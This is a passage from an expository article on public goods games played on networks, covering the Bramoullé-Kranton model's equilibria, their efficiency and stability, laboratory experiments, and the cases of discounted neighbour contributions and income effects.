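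A maximal independent set now supports a specialized equilibrium exactly when each outsider's contributing neighbours have targets that add up to at least the outsider's own. One neighbour with a high target can be enough, and so can several with low ones. If the centre's target is 3 and each leaf's is 1, the four leaves give 4 in total, which is enough. The star then has two specialized equilibria again, although the procedure finds only the one in which the centre contributes. It also has a distributed equilibrium, in which the centre gives ⅓ and each leaf gives ⅔. A star with equal targets never has a distributed equilibrium. If the centre's target is 5, the leaves' total of 4 is too small, and the centre gives all 5 itself in every equilibrium.

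In other networks, differences in targets remove many of the equilibria in which players share. When all players are linked to each other, they all benefit from the same total, which in equilibrium must meet the highest target. Anyone with a lower target therefore has more than they want and gives nothing. If only one player has the highest target, there is one equilibrium instead of infinitely many possible splits, and in it that player provides the whole total.

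On the path, raising b's target from 1 to 1.1 stops a and b from sharing. They could give only 1 between them, because a wants no more than that, so c would have to give the missing 0.1. Then d would give 0.9 to reach its own target of 1. But c would already get its full 1 from itself and d, so b could not give anything. The change also rules out the equilibrium in which only a and d contribute, because b would get only 1. Players c and d can still share while a gives 1, provided that c gives at least 0.1.

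### Which equilibria are best for the group

Whenever a contributor has neighbours, the group would gain if that contributor gave a little more. At the margin, the contributor's own benefit equals the cost, since b′(e*) = c, but each neighbour would gain. Contributors ignore their neighbours' gain when they decide how much to give.

The loss can be large. For two linked players in the example with b(x) = 2 ln(1 + x) and c = 1, the players contribute 1 unit in total in any equilibrium, and their payoffs sum to about 1.77. The highest possible sum is about 2.55, which requires 3 units. If both players raised their contributions from ½ to 1½, each one's payoff would rise from about 0.89 to 1.27. The equilibrium in which each contributes ½ is therefore not Pareto efficient, unlike pure equilibria in the best-shot game, which always are.

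To compare equilibria with each other, it helps to split the total payoff of the n players into three parts:

total payoff = n × b(e*) + the free riders' extra benefits − c × total contributions.

Everyone has at least e* within reach, which accounts for the first part. A free rider with sᵢ within reach has an extra benefit of b(sᵢ) − b(e*), while contributors have none. Specialization often takes more total effort than sharing, but it can give free riders much more than the e* they would have chosen on their own.

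On the circle of four, the distributed equilibrium costs (4/3)ce*, but nobody has access to more than e*. If two opposite players specialize, the cost rises to 2ce*, but each free rider has access to 2e*. A calculation in *Play on networks 1* implies that specialization is better for the group if b(2e*) − b(e*) > ce*/3, that is, if a second e* is worth more than a third of what it costs to provide. This condition holds in the logarithmic example, where specialization raises the total payoff from about 4.21 to 5.17. If b levelled off soon after e*, the distributed equilibrium would be better.

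The same example ranks the specialized equilibria on the three small graphs:

| Network | Contributors | Total contributions | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | a and c, or b and d | 2 | 4.36 |
| Path | a and d | 2 | 3.55 |
| Star | centre | 1 | 5.93 |
| Star | four leaves | 4 | 4.76 |
| Double star | one hub and the other hub's leaves | 4 | 8.92 |
| Double star | six leaves | 6 | 7.86 |

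Contributions on the path cost the same in all three cases, but a and d have only one link each. If b replaces a, c can use two contributions at once. This fits the 2007 paper's finding that specialization is good for society when the contributors are collectively linked to many others. An extra contributor can also be worth the cost. On a path of five players, the group in this example does better if the first, third and fifth contribute than if only the first and fourth do, though it does better still if only the second and fourth contribute.

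Pandit and Kulkarni (2016), in *Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks*, looked for conditions under which some specialized equilibrium is the best of all equilibria, including distributed and hybrid ones. Whether one is the best depends on how quickly the marginal benefit falls once a player has e*.

Suppose the slope of b hardly falls, so that b is almost a straight line. Each extra unit that reaches a free rider is then worth nearly c. Each unit from a contributor with d links gives the neighbours a total benefit of about dc, so the best equilibrium is roughly the one with the largest total contribution when each player's contribution is weighted by their number of links. Pandit and Kulkarni proved that, on any network, some specialized equilibrium has the largest weighted total among all equilibria. As b approaches a straight line, the total payoff in this equilibrium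 approaches the highest of any equilibrium.

A lottery gives a short proof of the result about weighted totals. In any given equilibrium, each contributor gets an independent alarm clock that goes off at a random time, at a constant rate proportional to their contribution. A contributor wins if their clock goes off before those of all their neighbours. This happens with probability xᵢ/(xᵢ + sᵢ), which equals xᵢ/e* because xᵢ + sᵢ = e* for every contributor. Two neighbours can't both win, so the winners form an independent set. If each winner gives e* and everyone else gives nothing, player i still gives xᵢ on average. The average weighted total is therefore unchanged, so at least one outcome of the lottery has a total at least as high as the original. Adding players to that outcome's winners until the set is maximal cannot lower the total, and it produces a specialized equilibrium.

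With equal weights, the same proof shows that some specialized equilibrium has the largest total contribution of any equilibrium, and so the highest cost. It also maximises the quadratic potential from Bramoullé and Kranton's survey, because at any equilibrium the potential equals e*/2 times the total contribution. As in the best-shot game, maximising the potential therefore selects an equilibrium with the highest cost.

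At the other extreme, b is almost flat beyond e*. Extra units are then nearly worthless to free riders, so the best equilibrium is the one with the least total effort. Pandit and Kulkarni showed that in a forest some specialized equilibrium achieves this minimum. Contributors in a forest stand alone or in pairs, and each single player or pair gives e* in total. Because there are no cycles, the effort within pairs can always be shifted so that one partner in each gives everything and every free rider still gets at least e*. Every equilibrium in a forest therefore has the same total effort as some specialized one. This can fail in networks with cycles. In the circle of four, the distributed equilibrium takes a third less effort than the specialized ones.

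If all maximal independent sets in a tree have the same size, as on the path, then all its equilibria have the same total cost. If the tree also has more than two players, every equilibrium with the highest total payoff is specialized, whatever the shape of the benefit function. On the path, when players a and b share a contribution, moving any of it from a to b leaves the total cost unchanged and benefits c, so the total payoff is highest when b gives all of it.

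### How a new link can make the group worse off

A new link lets two more people use each other's contributions, but it may also give them a reason to contribute less. If at least one of them was a free rider, the old equilibrium is still an equilibrium. A free rider who gains a contributing neighbour still wants to give nothing, and a contributor who gains a free-riding neighbour gets nothing from them and so keeps giving the same amount. No one's payoff falls, so the best equilibrium after the change is at least as good for the group as the old equilibrium.

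If both were contributors, each now has more than e* within reach and wants to give less. The double star shows what can happen next. Before the link between the hubs exists, there are two separate stars with three leaves each. The best equilibrium is for the two hubs to contribute, which gives a total payoff of 8b(e*) − 2ce*. Once the hubs are linked, the best equilibrium, as in the best-shot game, is for one hub and the other hub's three leaves to contribute. The free-riding hub now has 4e* within reach, but the number of contributors has doubled. The total payoff becomes

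8b(e*) + [b(4e*) − b(e*)] − 4ce*.

*Play on networks 1* points out that the group is worse off if the free-riding hub's extra benefit, b(4e*) − b(e*), is less than the extra cost of 2ce*. In the logarithmic example, the extra benefit is about 1.83 and the extra cost is 2, so the total payoff falls from 9.09 to 8.92. But if b is close enough to a straight line, the link helps, because the extra benefit can be almost 3ce*.

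Linking a hub to one of the other star's leaves raises the total payoff in this model, to about 9.90 in the example, because the leaf then has two contributing neighbours. The same link makes no difference in the best-shot game. Bramoullé and Kranton concluded in 2007 that a society can be better off with holes in its network. In this example, the useful hole is the missing link between the two hubs.

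Manso and Pourbabaee (2022), in *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge*, found a similar trade-off in a model where people can try new ideas or watch others do so. More links spread discoveries further, but they also give people more reason to leave the experimenting to others. Under some conditions, a better-connected society has less variety and lower welfare.

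## Which equilibria survive small disturbances

Most networks have several equilibria in the Bramoullé-Kranton model, and some have infinitely many. One way to choose between them is to check whether players return to the equilibrium after a small mistake. An equilibrium is a more plausible prediction if players soon return to it than if they drift away.

In their 2007 paper, Bramoullé and Kranton test an equilibrium's stability by changing every player's contribution slightly, up or down, without letting any contribution fall below zero. All players then respond at once, round after round, each giving the best response to what their neighbours gave in the previous round. The equilibrium is stable if there is some ρ > 0 such that play converges back to it after every disturbance that changes no contribution by more than ρ.

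An equilibrium survives small disturbances exactly when it is specialized and every free rider has at least two contributing neighbours. This means the contributors must form a maximal independent set of order 2 or more, where the order is the smallest number of links that any player outside the set has to players in it.

### Why each free rider needs two contributors

The proof relies on players giving less when they receive more. If everyone gives at least their equilibrium amount in one round, nobody gives more than that amount in the next round, and nobody gives less than it in the round after.

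Suppose Ann and Ben are linked and both contribute in some equilibrium, and their contributions each rise by a small amount δ while everyone else's stay the same. In the next round Ann and Ben each receive δ more than in equilibrium, so each gives δ less. Nobody else gives more than before, because nobody else receives less. In the following round Ann and Ben each receive at least δ less than in equilibrium, so each gives at least δ more. Their contributions keep alternating above and below their equilibrium levels, and play never returns to the equilibrium. Any equilibrium that is not specialized contains a pair like this, since a player who gives only part of e* must get the rest from a neighbour who contributes, so only specialized equilibria can survive small disturbances.

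Now suppose that the equilibrium is specialized, but Ann free rides and Ben is her only contributing neighbour. If Ann gives δ by mistake, Ben responds by giving e* − δ, while Ann responds to the e* that Ben gave before by going back to giving nothing. Ann then gives δ to cover the shortfall, while Ben, who has just received nothing from her, returns to e*. This is the state the disturbance created, so the cycle repeats. Ann's other neighbours are all free riders and give nothing in the rounds when Ben gives too little. Huang and colleagues point out that this part of the proof needs a link that runs both ways, because the disturbance has to travel from Ann to Ben and back.

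If each free rider has two contributing neighbours, small disturbances die out in two rounds. A disturbance is small here if it changes no contribution by more than e*/(2d), where d is the largest number of neighbours that any contributor has.

- In the first round, each free rider has two neighbours who still give at least e*/2 each, and so gives nothing. The contributors may cut back because of what free riders gave by mistake, but by no more than e*/2.
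- In the second round, each free rider still receives at least e* and gives nothing. The contributors received nothing from the free riders in the first round, so they all give e* again.

### The star and the path

On the star with four leaves, the equilibrium in which the leaves contribute survives small disturbances because the centre has four contributing neighbours. Let e* = 1, and suppose the leaves drop to 0.95 while the centre gives 0.05. In the first round, the centre stops contributing and the leaves stay at 0.95. In the second round, the leaves return to 1.

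The equilibrium in which only the centre contributes fails, since each leaf depends on the centre alone. If every leaf gives 0.05 by mistake, the error quadruples every second round until it can grow no further:

| Round | Centre gives | Each leaf gives |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

From then on, all five players alternate between giving 1 and giving nothing.

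Stable equilibria are not necessarily efficient. On both the star and the double star, the only stable equilibrium is the one in which all the leaves contribute, and in the logarithmic example it has the lowest total payoff of any equilibrium. Players with a single link must contribute in any stable equilibrium, because a non-contributor needs at least two contributing neighbours.

An equilibrium survives small disturbances only if every player who doesn't contribute is linked to at least two who do. No equilibrium on the path a-b-c-d passes this test. The end players a and d have one link each, so both would have to contribute, but then b's only contributing neighbour is a, and c's is d. On a path of five players, the equilibrium in which the first, third and fifth contribute passes, because the second and fourth each have two contributing neighbours. No equilibrium passes when two players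 are linked only to each other, or in any larger group where everyone is linked to everyone else, so the test can't be used to predict play on these networks.

### Testing connected sets of equilibria

Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, argue that the test should not be applied to single equilibria. The equilibria on the path form a continuum, so each one has others arbitrarily close to it. If a disturbance moves the players from one equilibrium to another nearby, no player has a reason to move back. The original equilibrium then fails the test even though the players have moved only slightly. On the star, a disturbance to the centre's equilibrium moves them far away from it.

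They instead ask whether play returns to a whole component, meaning a connected set of equilibria with no other equilibria nearby. A component can be a single point, as on the star, or a continuum, as on the path. A continuum exists whenever two maximal independent sets have the same size and differ in only one member, because the two players who replace each other must be neighbours and can share the effort. This condition alone guarantees a continuum on four of the six connected networks with four players and on 99.5% of the 11.7 million with ten.

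Bervoets and Faure also let players adjust gradually instead of jumping straight to their best responses. If BRᵢ(x) is player i's best response to the current contributions x, then xᵢ changes at the rate

ẋᵢ = BRᵢ(x) − xᵢ.

Everyone moves at the same time, and each player slows down as the gap closes. A component is an attractor if play that starts close enough to it always approaches it within a time limit that holds for all those starting points.

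Their theorem reduces this to a check on the network. In a specialized equilibrium, call a free rider a dependent of a contributor if that contributor is the free rider's only contributing neighbour. A component is an attractor exactly when

- it contains at least one specialized equilibrium, and
- in every specialized equilibrium it contains, any two dependents of the same contributor are linked to each other.

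The proof uses the quadratic potential. With e* = 1, this is

P(x) = Σ xᵢ − ½ Σ xᵢ² − Σ xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over all linked pairs. P rises whenever play is away from equilibrium, and it has the same value throughout a component. A component is therefore an attractor exactly when each of its points is a local maximum of P.

To see why the links between dependents matter, suppose that Ben contributes and has two dependents, Ann and Carol. Let Ben give 2ε less while Ann and Carol each give ε. If Ann and Carol are not linked, P rises by ε², so the original equilibrium was not a local maximum of P. Ann and Carol each have only 1 − ε within reach and want to give more, which leads Ben to give even less. If Ann and Carol are linked, all three have 1 within reach, so the new contributions are also an equilibrium.

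The centre of the star has four dependents, none linked to each other, so the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes also fails this test. An equilibrium of order 2 or more passes because no player has dependents. For isolated equilibria, Bervoets and Faure's condition agrees with Bramoullé and Kranton's.

Some equilibria always pass this test, whereas the original test can rule out all of them. This is because any component that contains a largest independent set is an attractor. In such a set, no contributor has two dependents with no link between them. If one did, we could replace that contributor with both dependents, neither of which has a link to any other member, and get a larger independent set. The same holds for every other specialized equilibrium in the component, because they all have equally many contributors. P is constant on the component, and at a specialized equilibrium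 it is half the number of contributors.

On the path, the largest independent sets have two members, and total effort is 2 at every equilibrium in the chain, so the chain is an attractor. Suppose a and d each give 1 and b gives 0.1 by mistake. Both a and b have more than they want, so they cut back at the same speed until a gives 0.95 and b gives 0.05, which is another equilibrium in the chain. Under Bramoullé and Kranton's dynamics, the efforts of a and b would instead alternate forever between (1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0).

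A continuum of equilibria can also fail to be an attractor. On a circle of six players, two opposite players can each give 1, and this equilibrium belongs to a continuum in which others share the effort. This continuum is not an attractor because each contributor's two neighbours are dependents with no link between them. The two equilibria in which every second player contributes are attractors.

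An attractor also doesn't have to contain a largest independent set. If two players are both linked to the same three others, and there are no other links, the equilibrium with two contributors and the one with three both have order 2 or more, so a network can have several attractors. Bervoets and Faure counted the attractors of every connected network of up to ten players and found that 68% of those with ten players have one, while a handful have six.

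The attractors stay the same if randomly chosen players respond one at a time, or if everyone moves at once in steps that gradually shrink towards zero (though not so fast that play stalls). They can differ if everyone keeps moving a fixed share κ of the way to their best response. With two linked players, play returns to the set of equilibria unless each player moves all the way to their best response (κ = 1). With three players who are all linked, it already fails to return at κ = ⅔. The condition on dependents assumes that a neighbour's contribution is worth as much as one's own; otherwise stability depends on an eigenvalue of the network.

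### What people do in the laboratory

Rosenkranz and Weitzel (2011), in *Network Structure and Strategic Investments*, tested the Bramoullé-Kranton model on 300 people, mostly students at Utrecht University, using all six connected networks with four players. Each group played 20 rounds on a network in fixed positions, and its members saw everyone's contributions and earnings after each round. Subjects could contribute any amount from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Their payoffs were a multiple of those in the logarithmic example, so the target amount was 1.

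The table leaves out the first five rounds, which Rosenkranz and Weitzel treated as practice. A group counts as near an equilibrium if its contributions were within 0.1 of the required amounts. A lasting equilibrium is one that a group stayed in or near for at least three rounds in a row.

| Network | Equilibrium of order 2 or more | Rounds exactly in equilibrium | Rounds in or near equilibrium | Lasting equilibria |
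|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | the three leaves | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4 |
| Circle | two opposite players | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2 |
| Circle with one diagonal | the two players off the diagonal | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1 |
| Triangle with a fourth player attached | none | 1.3% | 3.4% | 1 |
| Path | none | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0 |
| Everyone linked | none | 5.4% | 16.0% | 1 |
| All networks | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 9 |

Groups rarely reached an equilibrium, although they did so far more often than the 0.05% expected if they had chosen amounts at random. Seven of the nine equilibria that lasted had order 2 or more, as the theory predicts. But the nine account for only 45 of 3,360 rounds, and all four on the star network came from three of the 37 groups that played on it.

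The results on the star fit the stability test well. No group came near the equilibrium in which only the centre contributes, even though it has the higher total payoff. A simpler explanation is that the centre has a strong reason not to contribute, since it earns 100 units when the leaves contribute and about 14 when it contributes alone. Across all the networks, people with more links contributed less.

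The evidence also favours specialization. On the circle, no group came near the equilibrium in which all four people contribute equally. When everyone was linked to everyone else, any set of contributions adding up to 1 was an equilibrium, yet in 19 of the 30 rounds with an exact equilibrium, one person contributed the whole amount.

The experiment provides less evidence about the dynamics behind the two tests. Only 16% of choices were exact best responses to the previous round, and only 27% were within 0.1 of one. Nobody deliberately disturbed a group that had reached an equilibrium, so lasting three rounds is only a rough indication that an equilibrium would survive a disturbance. Groups also showed little sign of settling on the path's chain of equilibria, since they were near any part of it in only about one round in 50.

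Groups coordinated much better when they had only two choices. In *Experimental Games on Networks*, Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014) had 40 students in Innsbruck play a best-shot game for 40 rounds. Subjects got 100 units if they or a neighbour contributed, and contributing cost 50. In each round they played in new groups of five on one of three networks, knowing the network and their position in it. The networks were the path A-B-C-D-E, the same path with an extra link between B and D, and a network with the links A-B, B-C, B-D and D-E.

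On all three networks, subjects tended towards the equilibrium in which A, C and E contribute. It matched 87.6% of individual choices, and 52.5% of groups reached it exactly, whereas about 3% would have done so if everyone had chosen at random. The share of groups that reached it exactly rose from 36.9% in the first 20 rounds to 68.1% in the last 20. Each network also had an equilibrium with only two contributors, which would have raised the group's total from 350 to 400, but Charness and colleagues found no support for it.

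They explain this by what happens when a contributor stops. If A, C or E stops, usually only that player loses access and wants to change, so the group returns to the same equilibrium. With two contributors, at least two players lose access when one stops, and any of them might start contributing. The chosen equilibrium also has the most contributors, as do the equilibria that remain in Boncinelli and Pin's model when only contributors make mistakes.

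Having few links can't be the whole explanation, because B, C and D each have two links on the path, but C usually contributed while B and D rarely did. Order 2 can't be the whole explanation either. The set {A,C,E} has order 2 on the path, with or without the extra link, but only order 1 on the last network, where D's only contributing neighbour is E. Subjects still chose it there and ignored {A,C,D}, another equilibrium with three contributors. Charness and colleagues suggest that A, C and E may have looked like the natural choice because their positions in the diagram were symmetric.

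The success rates in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because five people with two choices each have 32 possible outcomes, while four people with 101 choices each have about 104 million. The best-shot result also rests on only four separate pools of ten subjects, who met each other repeatedly.

Another 80 subjects played the best-shot game knowing only how many links they had and how likely each network was. In theory, as in Galeotti and colleagues' model, people should then contribute only if their number of links is at or below a cutoff. When the network with the extra link had a probability of 20%, the predicted cutoff was one link. People with one link contributed 95% of the time, compared with 28% for those with two and 1% for those with three. When the probability was 80%, people with two links were also predicted to contribute, and their rate rose to 60%.

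## When a neighbour's contribution is worth less than one's own

In the Bramoullé-Kranton model, a unit contributed by a neighbour is worth as much as one's own, but in practice it is often worth less. A farmer learns more from their own plots than from a neighbour's, where the soil may differ. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, give the example of a block of flats, where each flat gets some warmth from the heating next door.

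Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, count each neighbour's unit as δ units, where δ is between 0 and 1. With the target amount scaled to 1, the best response is

max(0, 1 − δsᵢ),

where sᵢ is again the total that player i's neighbours give. If δ = 0, everyone gives 1, and if δ = 1, this is the earlier model. A pure equilibrium exists for every δ, because the best responses are continuous and lie between 0 and 1, so Brouwer's theorem applies as before. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, reach the same conclusion by another route, and their result also covers one-way links.

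### The quadratic potential

Equilibria depend only on best responses, so we can replace the payoffs with any others that lead to the same best responses. A convenient choice is

vᵢ = xᵢ − ½xᵢ² − δxᵢsᵢ.

If player i gives slightly more, vᵢ changes at the rate 1 − xᵢ − δsᵢ, which is zero when xᵢ = 1 − δsᵢ.

A potential for these payoffs has to change by the same amount as vᵢ whenever player i alone moves. The terms xᵢ − ½xᵢ² involve only one player, so we can add them up over all players. The term δxᵢxⱼ appears in the payoffs of both i and j if they are linked, and subtracting it once is right for both of them. This gives

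φ(x) = Σ xᵢ − ½ Σ xᵢ² − δ Σ xᵢxⱼ,

where the last sum runs over linked pairs. In matrix notation,

φ(x) = xᵀ1 − ½xᵀ(I + δG)x.

Here x is the column of contributions, xᵀ is the same list as a row, 1 is a column of ones and I is the identity matrix. G is the adjacency matrix, whose entry gᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are linked and 0 otherwise.

The construction works only if linked players affect each other equally. Suppose Ben's unit counts as 0.8 for Ann, but hers counts as only 0.3 for him. To match Ann's payoff, φ must include the term −0.8xᵢxⱼ, but to match Ben's it must include −0.3xᵢxⱼ instead. Monderer and Shapley's test compares the cross-derivatives −δgᵢⱼ and −δgⱼᵢ, which are equal when gᵢⱼ = gⱼᵢ.

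Rescaling can sometimes restore the balance, since multiplying a player's payoff by a positive constant doesn't change what they want to do. If hᵢⱼ is what j's unit is worth to i, the method needs positive constants αᵢ such that αᵢhᵢⱼ = αⱼhⱼᵢ for every pair. Constants of 3 for Ann and 8 for Ben work. In a forest where every link has an effect in both directions, we can always find such constants by starting at one player in each tree and working outwards. A one-way link rules them out, because one side of the equation is zero and the other is not.

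The potential φ gives a second proof that an equilibrium exists, since φ is continuous and therefore has a maximum over all combinations in which everyone gives between 0 and 1, and this maximum is an equilibrium. There may be other equilibria where no single player can raise φ but several could by changing their contributions together.

### What the lowest eigenvalue measures

Suppose each player has a number, not all zero, and we replace each number with the sum of the neighbours' numbers. If this multiplies every number by the same constant λ, the original list is an eigenvector of the network and λ is its eigenvalue. For example, the star with four leaves has an eigenvector with 2 at the centre and −1 at each leaf. The new numbers are −4 at the centre and 2 at each leaf, which are −2 times the old ones, so −2 is an eigenvalue, and it is the star's lowest.

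Suppose everyone contributes in some equilibrium, and a disturbance changes their contributions in proportion to this list, so that the centre gives a little more and the leaves a little less. Each player's best response changes by −δ times the sum of the neighbours' changes, which is 2δ times the player's own change. Players therefore want to undo part of the disturbance if δ is below ½, and to go further in the same direction if δ is above ½.

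The lowest eigenvalue, λmin, is the smallest value that 2 Σ εᵢεⱼ can take, where the sum runs over linked pairs and the squares of the numbers εᵢ add up to 1. A link lowers this sum if the numbers at its two ends have opposite signs, so λmin is far below zero when players fall into two groups with many links between them and few within them. When everyone is linked to everyone else, λmin is only −1. The absolute value of λmin is never greater than the largest number of links any player has.

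### When there is only one equilibrium

Bramoullé and colleagues proved that the equilibrium is unique if |λmin| < 1/δ. The proof looks at how φ changes along the straight line between two combinations of contributions. If d is the list of differences between them, the curvature of φ along the line is

−dᵀ(I + δG)d ≤ −(1 − δ|λmin|) Σ dᵢ².

The right-hand side is negative whenever |λmin| < 1/δ and the combinations differ, so φ curves downwards along every such line.

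Suppose x and y are two different equilibria. As we start to move from x towards y, φ cannot rise. Players who contribute at x are already at their best amount, so small changes in their contributions have no first-order effect on φ. Players who give nothing at x can only increase their contributions, which cannot raise φ either. Because φ curves downwards, it must then fall all the way to y and still be falling at y. Moving back from y towards x would therefore raise φ, which is impossible because y is also an equilibrium.

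In particular, the equilibrium is unique if δ times the largest number of links any player has is less than 1. The condition on the lowest eigenvalue is usually weaker. On the star with four leaves, it allows any δ below ½ rather than below ¼.

It is still stricter than necessary, because the star has only one equilibrium for every δ below 1. The centre never gives more than 1, so each leaf receives less than 1 and must contribute. If the centre gives t, each leaf gives 1 − δt. For t > 0, the centre's best response then requires

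t = 1 − 4δ(1 − δt), or t = (1 − 4δ)/(1 − 4δ²).

The centre's contribution is between 0 and 1 only if δ < ¼. For larger δ, the centre gives nothing and each leaf gives 1. The equilibrium in which only the centre contributes exists at δ = 1, but not if a neighbour's unit is worth even slightly less than one's own.

The star's equilibrium is unique only when the players' targets are suitable, as they are when everyone has the same target. Naghizadeh and Liu showed that on a network with equal two-way links, the eigenvalue condition is both necessary and sufficient for uniqueness to hold for all possible targets. Suppose δ = 0.8, the centre's target is 2 and each leaf's target is still 1. If the centre gives 2, each leaf receives 1.6 and wants to give nothing. If the leaves give 1 each, the centre receives 3.2 and wants to give nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria. In general, the centre alone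 and the leaves alone can both be equilibria if the centre's target is between 1/δ and 4δ, which is possible only if δ is at least ½.

If every player has the same number of links, k, and the same target, the condition is also essentially necessary for a unique equilibrium. Everyone contributing 1/(1 + kδ) is an equilibrium for every δ. If |λmin| > 1/δ, φ curves upwards in some direction, so its maximum must be at a point where at least one player contributes nothing. That point is a second equilibrium.

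### Which equilibria are stable

Bramoullé and colleagues test stability with the same gradual adjustment as Bervoets and Faure, and the stable equilibria are the strict local maxima of φ.

Let A be the set of contributors, and suppose every free rider receives strictly more than 1 after discounting. Free riders then have no reason to start contributing after a small disturbance, so stability depends only on the links within A. The equilibrium is stable exactly when |λmin(A)| < 1/δ, where λmin(A) is the lowest eigenvalue of the network formed by A and those links. Every network has a stable equilibrium for all but finitely many values of δ. If |λmin| > 1/δ for the whole network, every stable equilibrium has at least one free rider.

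The path a-b-c-d has a lowest eigenvalue of about −1.618, so its equilibrium is unique if δ is below about 0.618. In this equilibrium, a and d each give 1/(1 + δ − δ²), while b and c each give (1 − δ)/(1 + δ − δ²). Two more equilibria appear above 0.618. In one of them, a gives 1, b gives nothing, and c and d each give 1/(1 + δ). The other is its mirror image. Player b is willing to free ride if

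δ(1 + 1/(1 + δ)) ≥ 1,

which is equivalent to δ² + δ ≥ 1 and holds from the same threshold upwards.

| δ | Contributions of a, b, c, d | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0.80 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.86, 0.17, 0.17, 0.86 | no |
| 0.8 | 1, 0, 0.56, 0.56 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.56, 0.56, 0, 1 | yes |

As δ approaches 1, these three equilibria approach three points on the continuous chain that exists at δ = 1. The unstable one approaches the specialized equilibrium in which a and d contribute. In each stable equilibrium, two linked players still share the effort equally, so specialization does not explain the stability.

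Misiak and Dziubiński proved that the same eigenvalue test applies when randomly chosen players respond one at a time. They also calculated how fast play approaches a stable equilibrium. On the path, their formula implies that each round of four moves shrinks the remaining distance by about 42% at δ = 0.3 but by only 3% at δ = 0.6. Their simulations show that the lowest eigenvalue of the whole network doesn't determine the speed by itself. The star with four leaves has the same eigenvalues as a circle of four plus one player with no links, but near δ = ½ play converges much more slowly on the circle. Everyone on the circle contributes until δ = ½, whereas the star's centre has already stopped at δ = ¼, leaving only contributors who are not linked to each other.

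### Two networks with the same number of links

Two networks of six players show why the arrangement of links matters. In the complete bipartite network, the players form two groups of three, and each player is linked to everyone in the other group but nobody in their own. The prism consists of two triangles, with each corner of one linked to the matching corner of the other. Both networks have nine links, and every player has three neighbours, so everyone giving 1/(1 + 3δ) is always an equilibrium.

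The lowest eigenvalue is −3 for the bipartite network and −2 for the prism, so this equilibrium is unique and stable for δ below ⅓ on the first and below ½ on the second. If one player in the bipartite network gives more, all three neighbours cut back, and no two of them are linked. In the prism, two of the three neighbours are linked, so when one cuts back, the other has a reason to cut less.

At δ = 0.4, everyone in the prism gives about 0.45 in the only equilibrium. The bipartite network also has this equilibrium, but it is unstable there. In its two stable equilibria, each member of one group gives 1 and the other group gives nothing.

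Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to research by firms. They start with two regions, each containing four firms in a circle, and add four links in one of two ways. If every firm gets a link to the other region, the lowest eigenvalue is −3. If only two firms in each region get such a link, and the region's other two firms are linked to each other, the lowest eigenvalue is about −2.24. For δ between ⅓ and about 0.45, only some firms do research in the stable outcomes of the first network, while all do in the second. More contact between regions can thus concentrate research in fewer firms.

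### What remains of independent sets

When 0 < δ < 1 and everyone gives either 1 or nothing, a contributor gives 1 in equilibrium only if they receive nothing, so no two contributors can be linked. A free rider with k contributing neighbours receives δk, which is enough only if k ≥ 1/δ, so one contributing neighbour no longer suffices. The all-or-nothing equilibria are therefore exactly those in which the contributors form a maximal independent set of order at least 1/δ.

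| Network | Contributors when δ = 1 | Contributors when δ < 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Path | a and c; a and d; b and d | no such equilibrium |
| Star with four leaves | centre; four leaves | four leaves, if δ ≥ ¼ |
| Double star | six leaves; one hub and the other hub's leaves | six leaves, if δ ≥ ⅓ |
| Complete bipartite network | either group | either group, if δ ≥ ⅓ |
| Prism | two corners that are not linked | no such equilibrium |

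If δ is even slightly below 1, each free rider needs at least two contributing neighbours, the same requirement as in Bramoullé and Kranton's stability test at δ = 1. Below δ = ½, each needs at least three. The path and the prism have no maximal independent set of order 2, so they lose all their all-or-nothing equilibria as soon as δ falls below 1, although each still has a pure equilibrium in which some players give part of the target.

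Misiak and Dziubiński showed that if δ is above about 0.618, the contributors in any stable equilibrium form cliques (groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else), with no links between cliques. Each member of a clique of m contributors gives 1/(1 + (m − 1)δ). An independent set is the special case in which every clique has one member.

If δ ≥ 1/√2 (about 0.707), an equilibrium is unstable whenever a connected group of contributors is not a clique. Some member of such a group has two neighbours in the group who are not linked to each other. The adjacency matrix of these three players has lowest eigenvalue −√2, and adding the rest of the group cannot bring the lowest eigenvalue closer to zero.

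In one of the path's stable equilibria, the contributors form two cliques, a by itself and the pair c and d. The prism has a similar equilibrium for δ above 0.618, in which one corner gives 1 and the two corners of the other triangle that are not linked to it give 1/(1 + δ) each. For δ between ½ and 0.618, the prism instead has a stable equilibrium in which four players who form a path contribute and the other two free ride.

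Having more neighbours still makes a player less likely to contribute. Bramoullé and Kranton point out that if δ < 1 and every neighbour of player i, other than player j, is also a neighbour of j, then i gives at least as much as j in every equilibrium. On the path, player a therefore gives at least as much as player c, because a's only neighbour, b, is also c's neighbour.

As δ rises, the largest total contribution possible in equilibrium also falls or stays the same. At any equilibrium, φ is half the total contribution, so the equilibrium with the largest total maximises φ. Raising δ does not increase φ at any combination of contributions, so it cannot increase the maximum. On the path, the largest total falls from 4 at δ = 0 to 2.4 at δ = 0.5, and to 2 at δ = 1. Adding a link cannot increase the largest total either, for the same reason.

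### When contributions depend on income

People may also respond only partly to their neighbours because they have other uses for their money. *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015) studies people who divide their income between private consumption and a public good. A neighbour's unit of the public good is worth as much to them as their own. But when their neighbours give more, they usually cut their own contributions by less than the increase and spend the savings on private consumption.

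Let person i have income wᵢ, and let Qᵢ be what i's neighbours give. Person i can choose as if they had a combined income of wᵢ + Qᵢ, except that they cannot convert the neighbours' contributions into private consumption. Let γᵢ be the function that gives the amount of the public good i would buy at each level of combined income. The best response is

max(0, γᵢ(wᵢ + Qᵢ) − Qᵢ).

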